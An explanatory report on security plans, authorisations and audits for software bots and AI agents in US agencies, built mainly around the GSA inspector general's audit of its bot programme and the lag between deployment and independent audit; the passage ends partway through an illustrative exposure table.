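# Security plans, authorisation and audit for AI agents: covering software actors before deployment

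## What are a security plan, an authorisation and an audit?

Large organisations keep track of the risks in their computer systems mainly through security plans, authorisations and audits. A security plan is a document that describes one system and its protections. An authorisation is a named official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the people who built, run and approved the system. All three apply to software that acts by itself as well as to systems that people operate, but organisations have often deployed such software before any plan, authorisation or audit covered it.

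Most of the public evidence on security plans, authorisations and audits comes from the US government, because federal law requires agencies to use all three and agencies publish many of their audits. That law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), requires every agency to run a security programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards for these programmes and a seven-step procedure for meeting them, the Risk Management Framework. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies, makes the procedure compulsory. National security systems are partly exempt, because NIST's standards apply to them only if the officials in charge of them agree.

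The example throughout is an ordinary system, a payments database in a government agency. It holds suppliers' bank details and a record of every invoice. Clerks enter invoices, supervisors approve them, and each night the database sends a file of approved payments to the treasury, which pays them.

### What a security plan records

In June 2026, NIST replaced its 2006 guide to writing security plans with *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026). The revision puts the security plan alongside a privacy plan and a supply-chain plan, and encourages agencies to keep all three as machine-readable data that software can update, according to NIST's announcement, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*. In the public draft, Licata, McWhite and colleagues (2025) went through the contents element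 by element.

The plan depends on the authorisation boundary, the line around all the components that the official's approval will cover. For the payments database, the boundary might include the database server, the web form that clerks use and the backup storage, but not the treasury's system. Diagrams show the components, the direction in which data moves between them, and the points where data enters and leaves. Each connection across the boundary has its own entry. The entry for the nightly file to the treasury would list the agreement that covers it, with its start and end dates, the owner and authorisation status of the treasury's system, the type of data and the method of transfer.

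The plan then lists the system's controls. A control is a single required protection, such as removing accounts that are no longer needed. Agencies choose controls from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which addresses dangers including hostile attack, human error and natural disaster. The catalogue describes controls in general terms, and the plan adds the specifics. For the removal of old accounts, the entry would name the database administrator as the person responsible, set a deadline in days and state whether the arrangement is already working or only planned. The database inherits some controls, such as the locks on the data centre's doors, which protect every system in the building. For these, the plan refers to the document that describes them.

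A plan also has to describe who uses the system. The 2025 draft calls for a summary of the users and of the roles that need privileged access, meaning powers beyond an ordinary user's, such as creating accounts. The language is mostly about people. In the final guide's abstract, Licata and colleagues say that plans cover the conduct of "all individuals who manage, support, and access the system", but a payments database usually also has account holders that are not people.

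The general term for a software actor is non-person entity, meaning an account holder that is not human. A backup program that logs in to a database at midnight under its own account is one. A bot is software that follows fixed rules to imitate a person's actions on a computer. This is known in the industry as robotic process automation (RPA). A bot might open each emailed invoice, copy the amount and the supplier's number into the form that clerks use, and submit it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in other systems, with limited human intervention. An agent that handles disputed invoices might read a supplier's emails, search the database for earlier payments, conclude that the supplier has billed twice, and cancel the second payment.

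Bots and agents count as non-person entities when they have their own accounts. A bot that logs in with a clerk's password appears in the database's records as the clerk. An agency can list bots and agents in the plan. The standard control on account management already requires it to define which types of account a system allows, and those types include service accounts, which programs use.

### The seven steps, from preparation to monitoring

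The framework for turning a plan into an approval, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), predates the new guide and is still current. NIST designed the procedure to fit any kind of information system without modification, and only the choice and detail of the controls vary with the technology. An agency can therefore bring a bot or an agent under the framework without a new procedure.

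The **Prepare** step begins at the level of the whole agency. The head of the agency appoints a senior official for risk, and together they set a risk management strategy, including how much risk the agency will tolerate. For the payments database, NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) assigns the business side to define what the system is for, and the authorising official, who will later decide on approval, to set its boundary. The system owner, the manager answerable for the database, can then start drafting the plan.

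**Categorise.** The system owner and the owner of the information rate the harm that a leak, a false entry and an outage would each cause as low, moderate or high. The highest rating sets the category for the whole system. If one altered account number could send a large payment to a thief, the payments database is a high-impact system, even if a day's outage would do little harm. The authorising official reviews the rating, which goes into the plan with the reasons for it.

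**Select.** The system owner usually starts from NIST's standard set of controls for that category and adjusts it, recording why each control was added or removed. A control overlay, a set of additions and changes for one kind of technology, can save some of this work. Other officials advise, but only the authorising official can accept the risk of removing a control from the standard set. The authorising official, or a deputy, then approves the plan. This approval covers a list of protections for a database that may not exist yet, and the 2025 draft states twice that it is not permission to go live.

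**Implement.** Engineers build the controls. If the controls differ from the design, the system owner corrects the plan. From this step on, the plan should describe the database as it is.

In the assessment step, an assessor checks whether the controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) divides this step into six tasks: choosing the assessor, planning the assessment, testing the controls, reporting, fixing weaknesses, and drawing up a "plan of action and milestones" for those that remain. If the assessor finds eleven live accounts belonging to clerks who have left, the system owner can delete them and have the assessor test again, but under NIST's rules the original finding stays in the report. The owner can also attach a rebuttal, but that does not change the finding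 either.

The plan of action gives each weakness it lists a remedy, a budget and a date. It can omit any weakness that the authorising official decides to accept, so readers have to consult the assessment report to find those.

**Authorise.** The system owner assembles a package of the security plan, the assessment report, the plan of action and an executive summary. The authorising official, a senior person who answers for the decision, weighs the remaining risk to the agency, other organisations and individuals, then approves or refuses. Approval is usually a letter, the "authorization to operate" (ATO), which sets out the terms and conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest federal health insurance programmes, assigns this role to its chief information officer.

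An authorisation covers people, processes and technology working together for a particular mission, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief whose main complaint is that approvals in the US military take too long. The same program needs a separate authorisation for a different mission. On this account, a bot that takes over invoice entry from the clerks changes what the official approved, even if nobody has changed the database's code.

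**Monitor.** Once the database is live, the system owner and security staff keep checking the controls, report the system's state to the authorising official, and review the plan on a schedule the agency sets. The 2025 draft gives examples of events that call for an earlier review, including a new connection to another system, a security incident and a new authorising official. A change that significantly alters the risk can justify a new assessment and authorisation.

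Even without such a change, the traditional arrangement requires the official to renew an approval periodically. Under continuous authorisation, which NIST calls "ongoing authorization", constant monitoring replaces the periodic review and keeps the approval in force. CMS's *System Authorization* describes the traditional route as heavy on documentation and encourages CMS teams to move to continuous authorisation. When the agency retires the database, the plan should record the date, the instructions for wiping the storage and any data that went to other systems.

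### Assessment, monitoring and audit

The assessor, the monitoring staff and the auditor each write with a different employer in mind, though people outside the field tend to call all checking "auditing".

The assessor's work supports the authorisation. The authorising official decides how independent the assessor has to be, and the findings go into the official's package. The 2025 draft makes the plan the basis for deciding what to test, and describes the result as a "point-in-time" picture. Testing from the plan is a sensible way to check whether the agency has done what it wrote down, but it works poorly for finding what the agency forgot to include. If the plan for the payments database has no entry for the invoice bot, the assessor has little reason to look for the bot's account.

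Monitoring has the advantage of continuing after launch, when new accounts and connections appear. The people who run the system, or their colleagues, do most of the monitoring, and they report to the official who approved the system.

An auditor answers to neither the system owner nor the authorising official. In a US agency, the independent auditor is the inspector general, who works inside the agency but reports to both its head and Congress. FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year, which the inspector general either carries out or assigns to an outside auditor. The law requires tests on only a representative subset of the agency's systems, so the payments database might go untested for years. Inspectors general also publish separate audits on subjects they choose. They can recommend that the agency repair a system or switch it off, but they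 cannot order it to do so, and an audit report does not by itself cancel an authorisation.

### The nearest equivalents in companies

FISMA does not apply to a company that runs a payments database for itself rather than on behalf of a federal agency. The company may still choose to follow the framework, which NIST (2024) recommends for organisations of any size or sector. Most companies have procedures with a similar purpose under other names.

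Risk acceptance comes closest to the authorising official's decision. A manager agrees in writing to live with a known risk, typically by signing an entry in a risk register, a list of risks with an owner and a response for each. The manager could instead reduce the risk, avoid it, share it or transfer it, for instance to an insurer. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, where senior leaders can see them. But a signature in a register usually covers one risk, while an authorisation to operate covers a whole system, and no general law requires a company to get a signature before it starts running a database.

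Unlike risk acceptance, change approval requires a manager or committee to review and agree to a proposed change before engineers alter a live system. The review covers only that change, so a company can approve two hundred small changes to its payments database in a year without anyone deciding whether the database as a whole is still safe enough to run.

Internal audit resembles the inspector general's office in that the auditors are employees who report to someone above management, normally a committee of the board. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. The auditors' reports are private. Outsiders instead get an external assurance report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls. US cloud and software suppliers commonly use the SOC 2 report. One version examines the design of the controls on a single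 date, and the other also tests their operation over a period of months. Customers often insist on a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. The supplier decides which of its systems the report describes, and usually shows it only to customers who promise confidentiality.

The law does regulate companies' internal controls in one area, financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of companies listed in the US to assess these controls every year, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on them. The assessment would normally cover a payments database, because errors in it end up in the accounts. But its purpose is to keep the accounts accurate, so it might not cover a leak of suppliers' bank details that left every figure correct. The auditor's opinion is public, but the list of systems tested and any weaknesses the auditor judged too small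 to disclose are not.

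## What did auditors find when they examined one agency's software bots?

An inspector general's audit shows in detail how security plans and approvals at the US General Services Administration (GSA) dealt with bots. GSA manages federal buildings and does much of the government's purchasing. It began using bots in 2018, the year the Office of Management and Budget recommended them to agencies to free staff from repetitive work. In 2019 GSA founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network that helps other agencies run bots and had more than 1,400 members by 2024.

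GSA's inspector general began examining the security of the agency's bot programme in October 2022 and published the results in August 2024 as *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*. The auditors found that the security plans for systems used by bots did not properly cover the bots. GSA had never carried out the monitoring that its own policy required, and people kept their access to bots that GSA had retired. During the audit, managers deleted or weakened several of the requirements they had not met.

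### How GSA ran and approved its bots

In December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and 24 decommissioned ones. The Office of the Chief Financial Officer built bots for most of the agency, and a group in the IT department built them for its own office. The bots copied data, filled in forms, signed in to applications and sent emails. Few, if any, used AI. GSA's bot policy, the *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), allows AI in a bot only by exception, with additional approval from the chief information security officer and the security manager for the bot systems.

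The policy distinguishes "attended" from "unattended" bots. An employee known as the bot's custodian starts an attended bot, which then works under that employee's account. An unattended bot runs on a server under its own account, as a non-person entity. Developers write both kinds.

Before a bot goes live, the team that built it sends the programme's security staff a package that includes a questionnaire, a video of the bot running and diagrams of the data it moves. Once the bot is approved, the package becomes part of the authorisation for the platform that runs it. But the bot also logs in to other systems, like the payments database in the earlier example, and each of those has its own security plan and authorisation. The programme could therefore approve a bot that had no entry in the security plan for a system it used every day.

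### Security plans without the bots

The auditors picked 20 of the 119 active bots and found that these 20 interacted with 16 systems. They then compared the security plan for each system with GSA's rules. Most of the rules came from the March 2020 version of the bot policy. Under it, a plan had to list every bot that interacted with the system, show the data that the bots moved, and revise the descriptions of certain controls to take account of them. A separate policy on access control required plans to cover non-person entities. The results were poor:

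- None of the 16 plans had the updates that the bot policy required.
- Seven plans did not mention bots at all.
- Ten plans did not list non-person entities and authorise their access.

So nine plans mentioned bots in some way, and six dealt with non-person entities, but no plan did everything that the policy asked.

The auditors chose the 20 bots deliberately rather than at random (a judgmental sample), so they do not project the results to all 21 GSA systems that bots used. This limitation matters less than usual because the sample covered 16 of the 21 systems. Even if the plans for the other five were perfect, about three-quarters of the 21 plans fell short.

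Some of the missing plan updates may have been for bots that GSA had exempted. GSA introduced the requirement to update plans in November 2019, then dropped it for "simple" bots in March 2020. The current policy limits that category to bots with a "no" to every risk question on the questionnaire. The auditors tested GSA against the March 2020 version, but their report does not separate simple bots from complex ones.

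This would not do much to justify the plans. GSA's general security policy requires a plan to document all data flows, and the access control policy requires it to cover non-person entities. As the auditors describe them, neither policy exempts simple bots. GSA does not seem to have raised this point in its defence, since it is not among the objections the auditors summarised.

The gaps also carry over into assessments, because assessors start from the plan. NIST told agencies in its guidance at the time to keep plans current for that reason, but an assessor reading seven of the 16 plans would have found no sign of a bot.

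GSA's staff disagreed about who was responsible for getting security plans updated. The bot policy required the bot programme's managers to ensure that system owners updated their plans. Two security officials for the bot systems said that this was beyond the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority. One of them and the chief information security officer later agreed that the programme should at least track the updates. The auditors accepted that each system's staff are ultimately responsible for its plan, but added that the bot programme is best placed to know which bots use which systems.

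That last point is persuasive, particularly for simple bots. The March 2020 revision had removed the requirements to get a system owner's approval for a simple bot and to update the plan. An owner who was not asked for approval might not have known there was anything to update.

### Monitoring that GSA never carried out

The March 2020 policy also called for "baseline monitoring" of running bots, but GSA never developed the ability to do it. Managers were supposed to establish what each bot normally did and receive an alert if it accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than its authorisation allowed. For example, they would receive an alert if an invoice bot that usually copied 200 records a night copied 20,000.

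Custodians were required to check their bots' activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing, but they could not because nobody had given them access to the logs. The programme was also required to review each bot's security controls and activities every year, after which GSA would decide whether to approve the bot for continued use. The programme did not complete these reviews, and the audit report gives no separate reason why.

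As a general explanation, managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in it. This is more plausible for some duties than for others. Baseline monitoring needs software that can track every bot, and checking the logs of 119 bots weekly would mean more than 6,000 reviews a year. But granting permission to read a log is a small administrative task, and reviewing 119 bots annually would mean two or three reviews a week. The auditors did not decide which duties were realistic. They recommended a full assessment of the policy, including whether GSA had designed its monitoring controls effectively.

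The duties stayed in the policy for almost three years, and anyone who read it during that time would have concluded that GSA was monitoring its bots closely.

### Access to decommissioned bots

When GSA decommissions a bot, its custodians and developers no longer need access to the bot, or to the systems and data it used unless they need them for other work. For this part of the audit, the auditors examined the records for all 24 decommissioned bots rather than a sample. These bots had 56 custodians and 13 developers in total.

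GSA had removed access within 14 days for only one of the 56 custodians. For more than four months, two custodians kept access to a bot that had handled personal information, including social security numbers. In another case, seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a bot with similar data. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors checked, and managers removed it promptly once they heard.

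GSA had not removed developers' access for any decommissioned bot. This finding rests on a statement by the programme's director rather than a test of each account. The systems involved held personal, financial and procurement-sensitive information. The director said the access had remained because GSA set up the programme without considering how to decommission a bot.

GSA disputed the 14-day standard. It said its access control policy only requires someone to notify the account manager within 14 days that a person no longer needs an account, and sets no deadline for removing the access. GSA seems to be right about the wording of the rule. The auditors first describe the 14 days as a deadline for notification, then treat it as a deadline for removal, and they do not address the difference in their reply to GSA. The figure of 55 late removals out of 56 is therefore a good measure of how slow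 GSA was but not an exact count of breaches, although delays of four and ten months are hard to defend on either reading.

GSA also said that it promptly disables bots it no longer needs, which reduces the risk that someone will use one. However, disabling a bot does not address the concern about developers, who, according to the director, also kept access to the systems and data behind the bots.

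Managers had requested the removal of access through informal channels and had not documented the requests. The programme could not prove that anyone had removed three custodians' access, and some removal records did not name the custodians. The auditors judged the data reliable enough for their purposes, but found that the programme could not always confirm when, or whether, a person had lost access.

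In June 2023, in response to the audit, the programme created a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. The auditors were not satisfied with the process because its deadline did not match the 14 days in the access control policy, the bot policy did not include it, and it did not apply to developers.

### Changes to the policy during the audit

GSA published a new version of the bot policy in February 2023, four months after the audit began. The security manager for the bot systems had told the auditors that the programme would remove or modify the requirements it was not meeting. The main changes were these:

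| Duty | March 2020 version | February 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the plans of systems that bots use | Required, except for simple bots | "Suggested actions"; system owners make the updates "they deem necessary" |
| Baseline monitoring | Alerts when a bot handles more data than it should | Developers describe an unattended bot's expected behaviour "where possible and practical"; no duty to monitor against it |
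| Log reviews | Weekly, by the custodian | None |
| Annual review | Covers each bot's security controls and activities | Covers privacy forms; a review of the whole package comes only when the platform's authorisation expires |

The auditors wrote that GSA had "eliminated" all three monitoring duties. That is right in substance, although a small part of two of them remains. Developers of unattended bots still record information that a monitoring system would need, such as how often the bot should run and how many files it reads on average. The policy also still has a section called "Bot Annual Review". For complex bots, the policy requires the team to have any change that could affect privacy or security reviewed.

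The new text is partly inconsistent. One passage makes system owners responsible for verifying that their plans are up to date, but it refers them for instructions to the appendix where the updates are now only suggested.

In the version history, GSA says it made the changes to reflect "current GSA process and guidance" and to bring the documentation requirements into line with current practices. It does not mention the audit there, but managers told the auditors that they had changed the controls in response to the audit's inquiries.

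In GSA's defence, a requirement that nobody follows protects nothing, and an agency can have good reasons to withdraw one whose burden outweighs its benefit. The chief information security officer also approved the new version of the rules, so a senior official did take responsibility for it. The GSA Office of Inspector General objected to how GSA made the changes. Managers changed the rules as the auditors pointed out each failure, without first assessing what the programme as a whole needed. The new version brought GSA into compliance with its own monitoring rules, but GSA was not monitoring its bots any more closely than before.

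In its comments on the audit, GSA promised to revise the policy so that security plans would again have to address bots. In under five years, it had introduced this rule, waived it for simple bots, made it optional and then promised to restore it.

### GSA's reply, and the question of harm

GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer agreed with all the recommendations but "did not entirely agree" with the finding behind them. They objected most strongly to the auditors' statement, in the background section of the audit report, that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records by mistake before GSA noticed. GSA replied that its controls made this "technically impossible".

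The auditors answered that the sentence described a general risk and was not an audit finding. They had taken the risk from a guide in which the Federal RPA Community of Practice (2020) wrote that flawed logic can have a large effect because a single automation can process tens of thousands of transactions. This was awkward for GSA, which had founded the group and whose chief financial officer chaired it when the guide came out.

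GSA also qualified its claim, saying that its controls do not let a bot delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". Such controls may well stop a bot from going beyond its instructions, but they would not help if the instructions were wrong. If a developer programmed a bot to overwrite outdated supplier records but made a mistake in the rule for identifying them, the bot would overwrite good records as programmed. It is not clear from the audit report whether GSA had a further control that would catch this, such as a limit on the number of changes, and the report contains no test of the controls that GSA cited. Neither the audit nor GSA's reply, as the auditors quote it, shows whether mass deletion was possible at GSA.

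GSA wrote that its policy updates had "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". The auditors repeated that GSA had removed requirements as the auditors pointed out failures to meet them. In the auditors' summary of its comments, GSA does not explain how fewer checks after launch would keep a bot secure.

GSA made a broader defence in its response letter, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program*. GSA wrote that there was no federal guidance on bots, so it had deliberately revised its security protocols as the programme grew and new problems emerged. This is a somewhat convincing explanation of why the first policy was overambitious, but a weaker answer to the audit, because the auditors mostly held GSA to its own rules. NIST's 2006 guide to security plans also applied to systems whether or not bots used them.

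The letter ended by claiming that GSA had "avoided any RPA-related security incidents to date". The audit report does not contradict this, and it documents no case in which a bot destroyed records or leaked data, or in which a former custodian misused access. It consistently describes the weaknesses in terms of risk, saying that they left systems and data "at risk of exposure". The auditors set out to compare GSA's practice with its rules, and they do not list a search for incidents among their methods.

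No incidents are known, but GSA could have missed some because it did not carry out the baseline monitoring and log reviews it had planned to use to detect bots that handled too much data or made errors. An obvious disaster, such as the loss of a whole database, would presumably have come to light anyway, but a bot that copied a few hundred records it should not have read might have gone unnoticed. GSA may have had other security tools that would have caught it, but the audit did not examine them. The evidence therefore supports a finding of weak controls but leaves open whether they ever caused any damage.

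### What has happened to the recommendations

The auditors made seven recommendations, and three of them are no longer on the list of open ones. These asked GSA to:

- require updates to security plans as part of the approval process for bots;
- make sure that system owners consider whether their controls need to change when a bot arrives;
- create a full process for removing custodians' and developers' access, with records to prove it.

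The other four recommendations were not fully implemented on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). GSA still had to complete a comprehensive assessment of the bot policy, including its monitoring controls, and develop a way to enforce it. It also had to finish two reviews of the security plans for every system that bots currently use, one to check whether the plans address bots and non-person entities and one to check whether their controls need updating. The GSA Office of Inspector General lists the same four as unimplemented in its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) and in its entry for the audit on the government's public website for such reports.

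GSA appears to have finished writing procedures for new and retiring bots. It still has to check the existing plans and make sure that people follow the policy, which are the areas where the auditors had found problems. Almost twenty months after the audit report, GSA had not finished reviewing the plans. It may have corrected many of them by then, since a recommendation stays open until the agency has done everything it calls for.

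GSA expected to finish all four by 31 July 2025. By the end of September 2025 it had moved the date to 31 August 2026, according to its *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2025). The only reason the report gives is that the audit was "in the Implementation Stage".

The GSA Office of Inspector General sometimes checks whether GSA has done what it promised after an audit. *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*, which followed a separate audit of the savings GSA claimed from its bots, concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action. The office's list of reports from late August to 10 November 2026 includes reviews of this kind for two other audits, one about building maintenance and one about Chinese-made cameras, but none for the security of the bots.

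## How long does it take for an audit to catch up with a deployment?

Audit lag is the time from a software actor's first live access to the first published independent finding about it. It consists of the wait before an audit begins, the fieldwork in which auditors gather and test evidence, and the reporting period in which they write up their findings, collect the agency's comments and publish:

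audit lag = waiting time + fieldwork + reporting time

A flaw present on the first day of deployment lasts until the agency fixes it, so the time from the report to the correction adds to the audit lag. Auditors largely control when an audit starts and how long it takes, while the agency controls most of the correction.

### The GSA timeline

GSA introduced its bot programme in January 2018. Its inspector general worked on the security audit from October 2022 to March 2024 and published the report in August 2024. The audit began about 57 months after GSA introduced the programme, the fieldwork took 17 months, and the report took another 5. The whole process took about 79 months, or a little over six and a half years.

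Waiting took up almost three-quarters of that time, and some of it came after the auditors had chosen the subject. The GSA Office of Inspector General included the audit in its plan for fiscal year 2022 but didn't begin work until October 2022, the month after that fiscal year ended.

The 79-month lag is for the programme as a whole, and many of the bots were much younger. GSA's financial report for the fiscal year ending in September 2020 counted over 70 bots. By December 2022 the agency had 143, including the 24 it had retired. So roughly half had been live for less than four years when the audit report came out. For a bot that started work in December 2022, the month from which the auditors took their sample, the lag was only 20 months.

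GSA fixed some problems during the audit, including eight custodians' leftover access to retired bots, but four recommendations were still open in March 2026, more than eight years after the programme began.

Before the security audit, the same inspector general had reported in November 2023 on the savings that GSA claimed from its bots. GSA had written that the bots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year, but it had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots, and it did not track what each bot cost. GSA's lag is 70 months if an independent finding on any subject counts, and 79 months if the finding has to be about security.

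The savings audit does have an end date for the correction, because the GSA Office of Inspector General published a favourable follow-up review on 18 June 2026, almost 31 months after the report. The reviewers read GSA's documents and did "limited testing" of the new procedures. The correction took at most 31 months, and GSA may have finished it long before the review, but the public had to wait until then for independent confirmation. That confirmation came 101 months after the programme started.

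### Other audits of bots

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started a bot programme in October 2018 and put its first bot into use in February 2020. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) announced an evaluation in November 2021, in *HUD's RPA Activities Evaluation* (2021), and published the results 15 months later. That was 36 months after the first bot went into use and 52 months after the programme started, which is the starting point used in the GSA case.

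HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) reported results similar to GSA's. HUD had authorised its bot platform after an assessment of the platform's security requirements and risks. The platform could keep central logs of what the bots did, but it was not storing any, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor that administered the platform had noticed. At least two people had access they did not need. One had received it to test a bot and still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. HUD OIG recommended that the department capture and monitor the logs. Three days before the report came out, GSA had dropped weekly log reviews from its bot policy.

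The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a much shorter lag. In May 2019 it deployed a bot that collects information from government websites to help staff decide whether a company is fit to receive a contract. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) began an audit in September 2019, finished its fieldwork in July 2020 and published its report that September. The audit began 4 months after deployment, the fieldwork took 10 months and the report took another 2, for a total of 16 months.

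However, this was an audit of efficiency and management. In TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), the auditors mainly asked whether staff used the bot enough, what it cost and whether the IRS had a proper structure for running such projects. They reviewed the IRS's test results and were satisfied that it had tested the key requirements, but they did not check the bot's accuracy themselves. The 16 months are therefore the time it took to produce a finding about management. A security finding presumably took longer, and may never have been made.

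Even so, the early start let TIGTA point out, before most of the IRS's bots were running, that the programme lacked an approved charter and a suitable development method. The IRS had two automations in use, the contracting bot and a chatbot that answered employees' questions about Windows 10, and had begun work on five more. GSA already had more than a hundred bots when its auditors arrived.

| Agency and main subject of the audit | Start | Audit began | Report | Wait (months) | Fieldwork and reporting (months) | Lag (months) |
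|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS: efficiency and management | May 2019 (first bot) | September 2019 | September 2020 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| HUD: programme maturity, including security | February 2020 (first bot) | November 2021 | February 2023 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| GSA: savings | January 2018 (programme) | – | November 2023 | – | – | 70 |
| GSA: security | January 2018 (programme) | October 2022 | August 2024 | 57 | 22 | 79 |

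The start dates are not quite comparable, because GSA's is for the programme rather than its first bot. If GSA's first bot went live at the end of 2018, the security lag would be 68 months instead of 79, still the longest here. The savings row has a dash because the inspector general's follow-up review gives only the date of the report.

At both GSA and the IRS, auditors published an audit of the bots' savings before one of their security. That order is understandable, because the bots were meant to save staff time, but it means a programme can look fully audited when nobody independent has examined its accounts and permissions.

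The table omits agencies that have bots but no published audit. The Pentagon, for example, had more than 600 automations in 2022, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Failed Its Audit Again, But Says Bots Could Change That* (2022). No audit of their security appears to have been published. If so, the lag for the oldest is more than four years and still growing.

Companies' bots are missing here because internal audit reports are private, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company audited its bot after four months or never did.

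### Audits of AI

Published audits of government AI have often examined whether agencies know what AI they have and have written the required policies. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and helps them win government contracts, has had two such reviews in 2026.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, began auditing the Small Business Administration (SBA) in September 2024 and published *AI in Small Business Contracting* on 4 May 2026. Much of the report is about how AI might help with contracting, but the auditors also checked whether the SBA had published the yearly inventory of AI uses that a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require from agencies. The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026.

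One of the missing entries was a machine learning model the SBA adopted in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials told GAO they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. GAO gives only the year of adoption, so the lag for this model was between 53 and 64 months. The SBA had stopped using the model before the public could read about the omission.

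The SBA's AI systems also changed a great deal between the start of GAO's audit and its publication. An internal list from 2024 had 21 uses at various stages. In March 2025 the SBA paused all of its AI, and according to officials every use on that list had by then been retired or paused, or had never gone live. The agency then started seven new pilots, or preparations for pilots, between June and December 2025. The same could easily happen during an audit of AI agents, which an agency can set up and withdraw quickly.

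The SBA's own inspector general followed with a shorter document, a management advisory, on 28 September 2026. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the SBA had not finished an AI strategy, written a policy on generative AI, convened its AI governance board or set up a way to identify "high-impact" uses, for which federal rules require extra safeguards. The agency agreed to all six recommendations.

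The inspector general paid particular attention to a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was not in the inventory. This was the second time the SBA had left out a tool for this purpose. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, and this seems the better reading of the category.

Bracken connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company. If the pilot started then, its lag was about eight months, half that of the IRS bot. The shorter lag is encouraging, but the finding was that the SBA had failed to list and classify the pilot, which is much quicker to establish than whether the pilot's access is secure.

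Other auditors have also begun to cover AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that TIGTA examined how the IRS documents its checks on data quality in high-impact models. Outside the US, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) lists the government's key AI systems as of September 2025.

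FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general published a concern about patient safety while the review of AI in health care was still going on. Audit lag ends with the first published finding, so an interim warning like this one shortens it even if the final report takes another year.

No government auditor appears to have published an audit specifically of AI agents. In the GAO report, AI agents come up mainly as something agencies might use later, for instance to alert other agencies automatically that their data are incomplete. The time from deployment to audit therefore can't yet be measured for government agents, and the figures for bots and other kinds of AI are the nearest substitute.

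### How many agents are running without approval?

The best figure comes from an inspection at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and it counts uses of AI rather than agents. The department's inspector general published the report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, in May 2026. Of the 82 AI uses that the inspectors identified, 73 had no authorisation to operate and did not appear in the department's system for tracking cybersecurity, according to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. Two of the other nine had an authorisation but lacked required security documents, which leaves seven with both, or fewer than one in ten of all the uses identified.

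Government Executive (2026) reported that the department had prioritised using AI over setting up controls for it. The absence of these 73 systems from the tracking system is a particular problem for auditors, who cannot select them for testing if they choose from such a list.

The figure does not show that 73 AI systems were running without approval. Federal inventories of AI uses must include pilots, projects that are not yet fully deployed and recently retired uses. If the 82 came from such an inventory, some of the 73 may not have needed an authorisation at the time. It would also be wrong to apply the proportion to agents, since an "AI use" might be anything from a translation tool to software that changes records.

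Surveys might show sooner than audits how many agents lack approval, but the public evidence from them is thin. Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating agentic AI security challenges in the federal boundary* presents responses on AI agents from 150 senior US federal and defence leaders. Its sponsor, Okta, sells software for managing accounts and access, so it has an interest in the results. The public summary says that the responses "indicate a need for security and governance", but gives no percentages, question wording or explanation of how the 150 were chosen, so it cannot support any estimate of how many agents lack approval.

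A better-designed survey would still depend on what the respondents know. At HUD, the office that ran the bots reported 14 in use. The evaluators asked the intended users and found seven. Program offices had abandoned two, three had never gone into use, and two were parts of a process that its users regarded as a single bot. The SBA reported no AI when it had some. Senior leaders who answer a questionnaire about agents could also report too many or too few. An inspector will usually get a more reliable answer by asking for the signed authorisation.

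### Counting exposure as well as lag

Audit lag treats a programme with one agent and a programme with a thousand alike. To see how much untested activity builds up, an organisation can measure exposure, the sum over all agents of the days each was live before its first independent test:

exposure = Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the day agent i went live and tᵢ is the day of its first independent test. If the organisation retires the agent before anyone tests it, tᵢ is the day of retirement. If the agent is still live and untested, tᵢ is today. The count stops at the test because managers can act on an auditor's findings before the report is issued, as GSA's managers did with the eight custodians.

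Suppose the agency with the payments database introduces four agents in its first 200 days, and an independent tester examines every live agent on day 200. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Goes live | Count stops | Untested days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles disputed invoices | Day 0 | Day 200 (test) | 200 |
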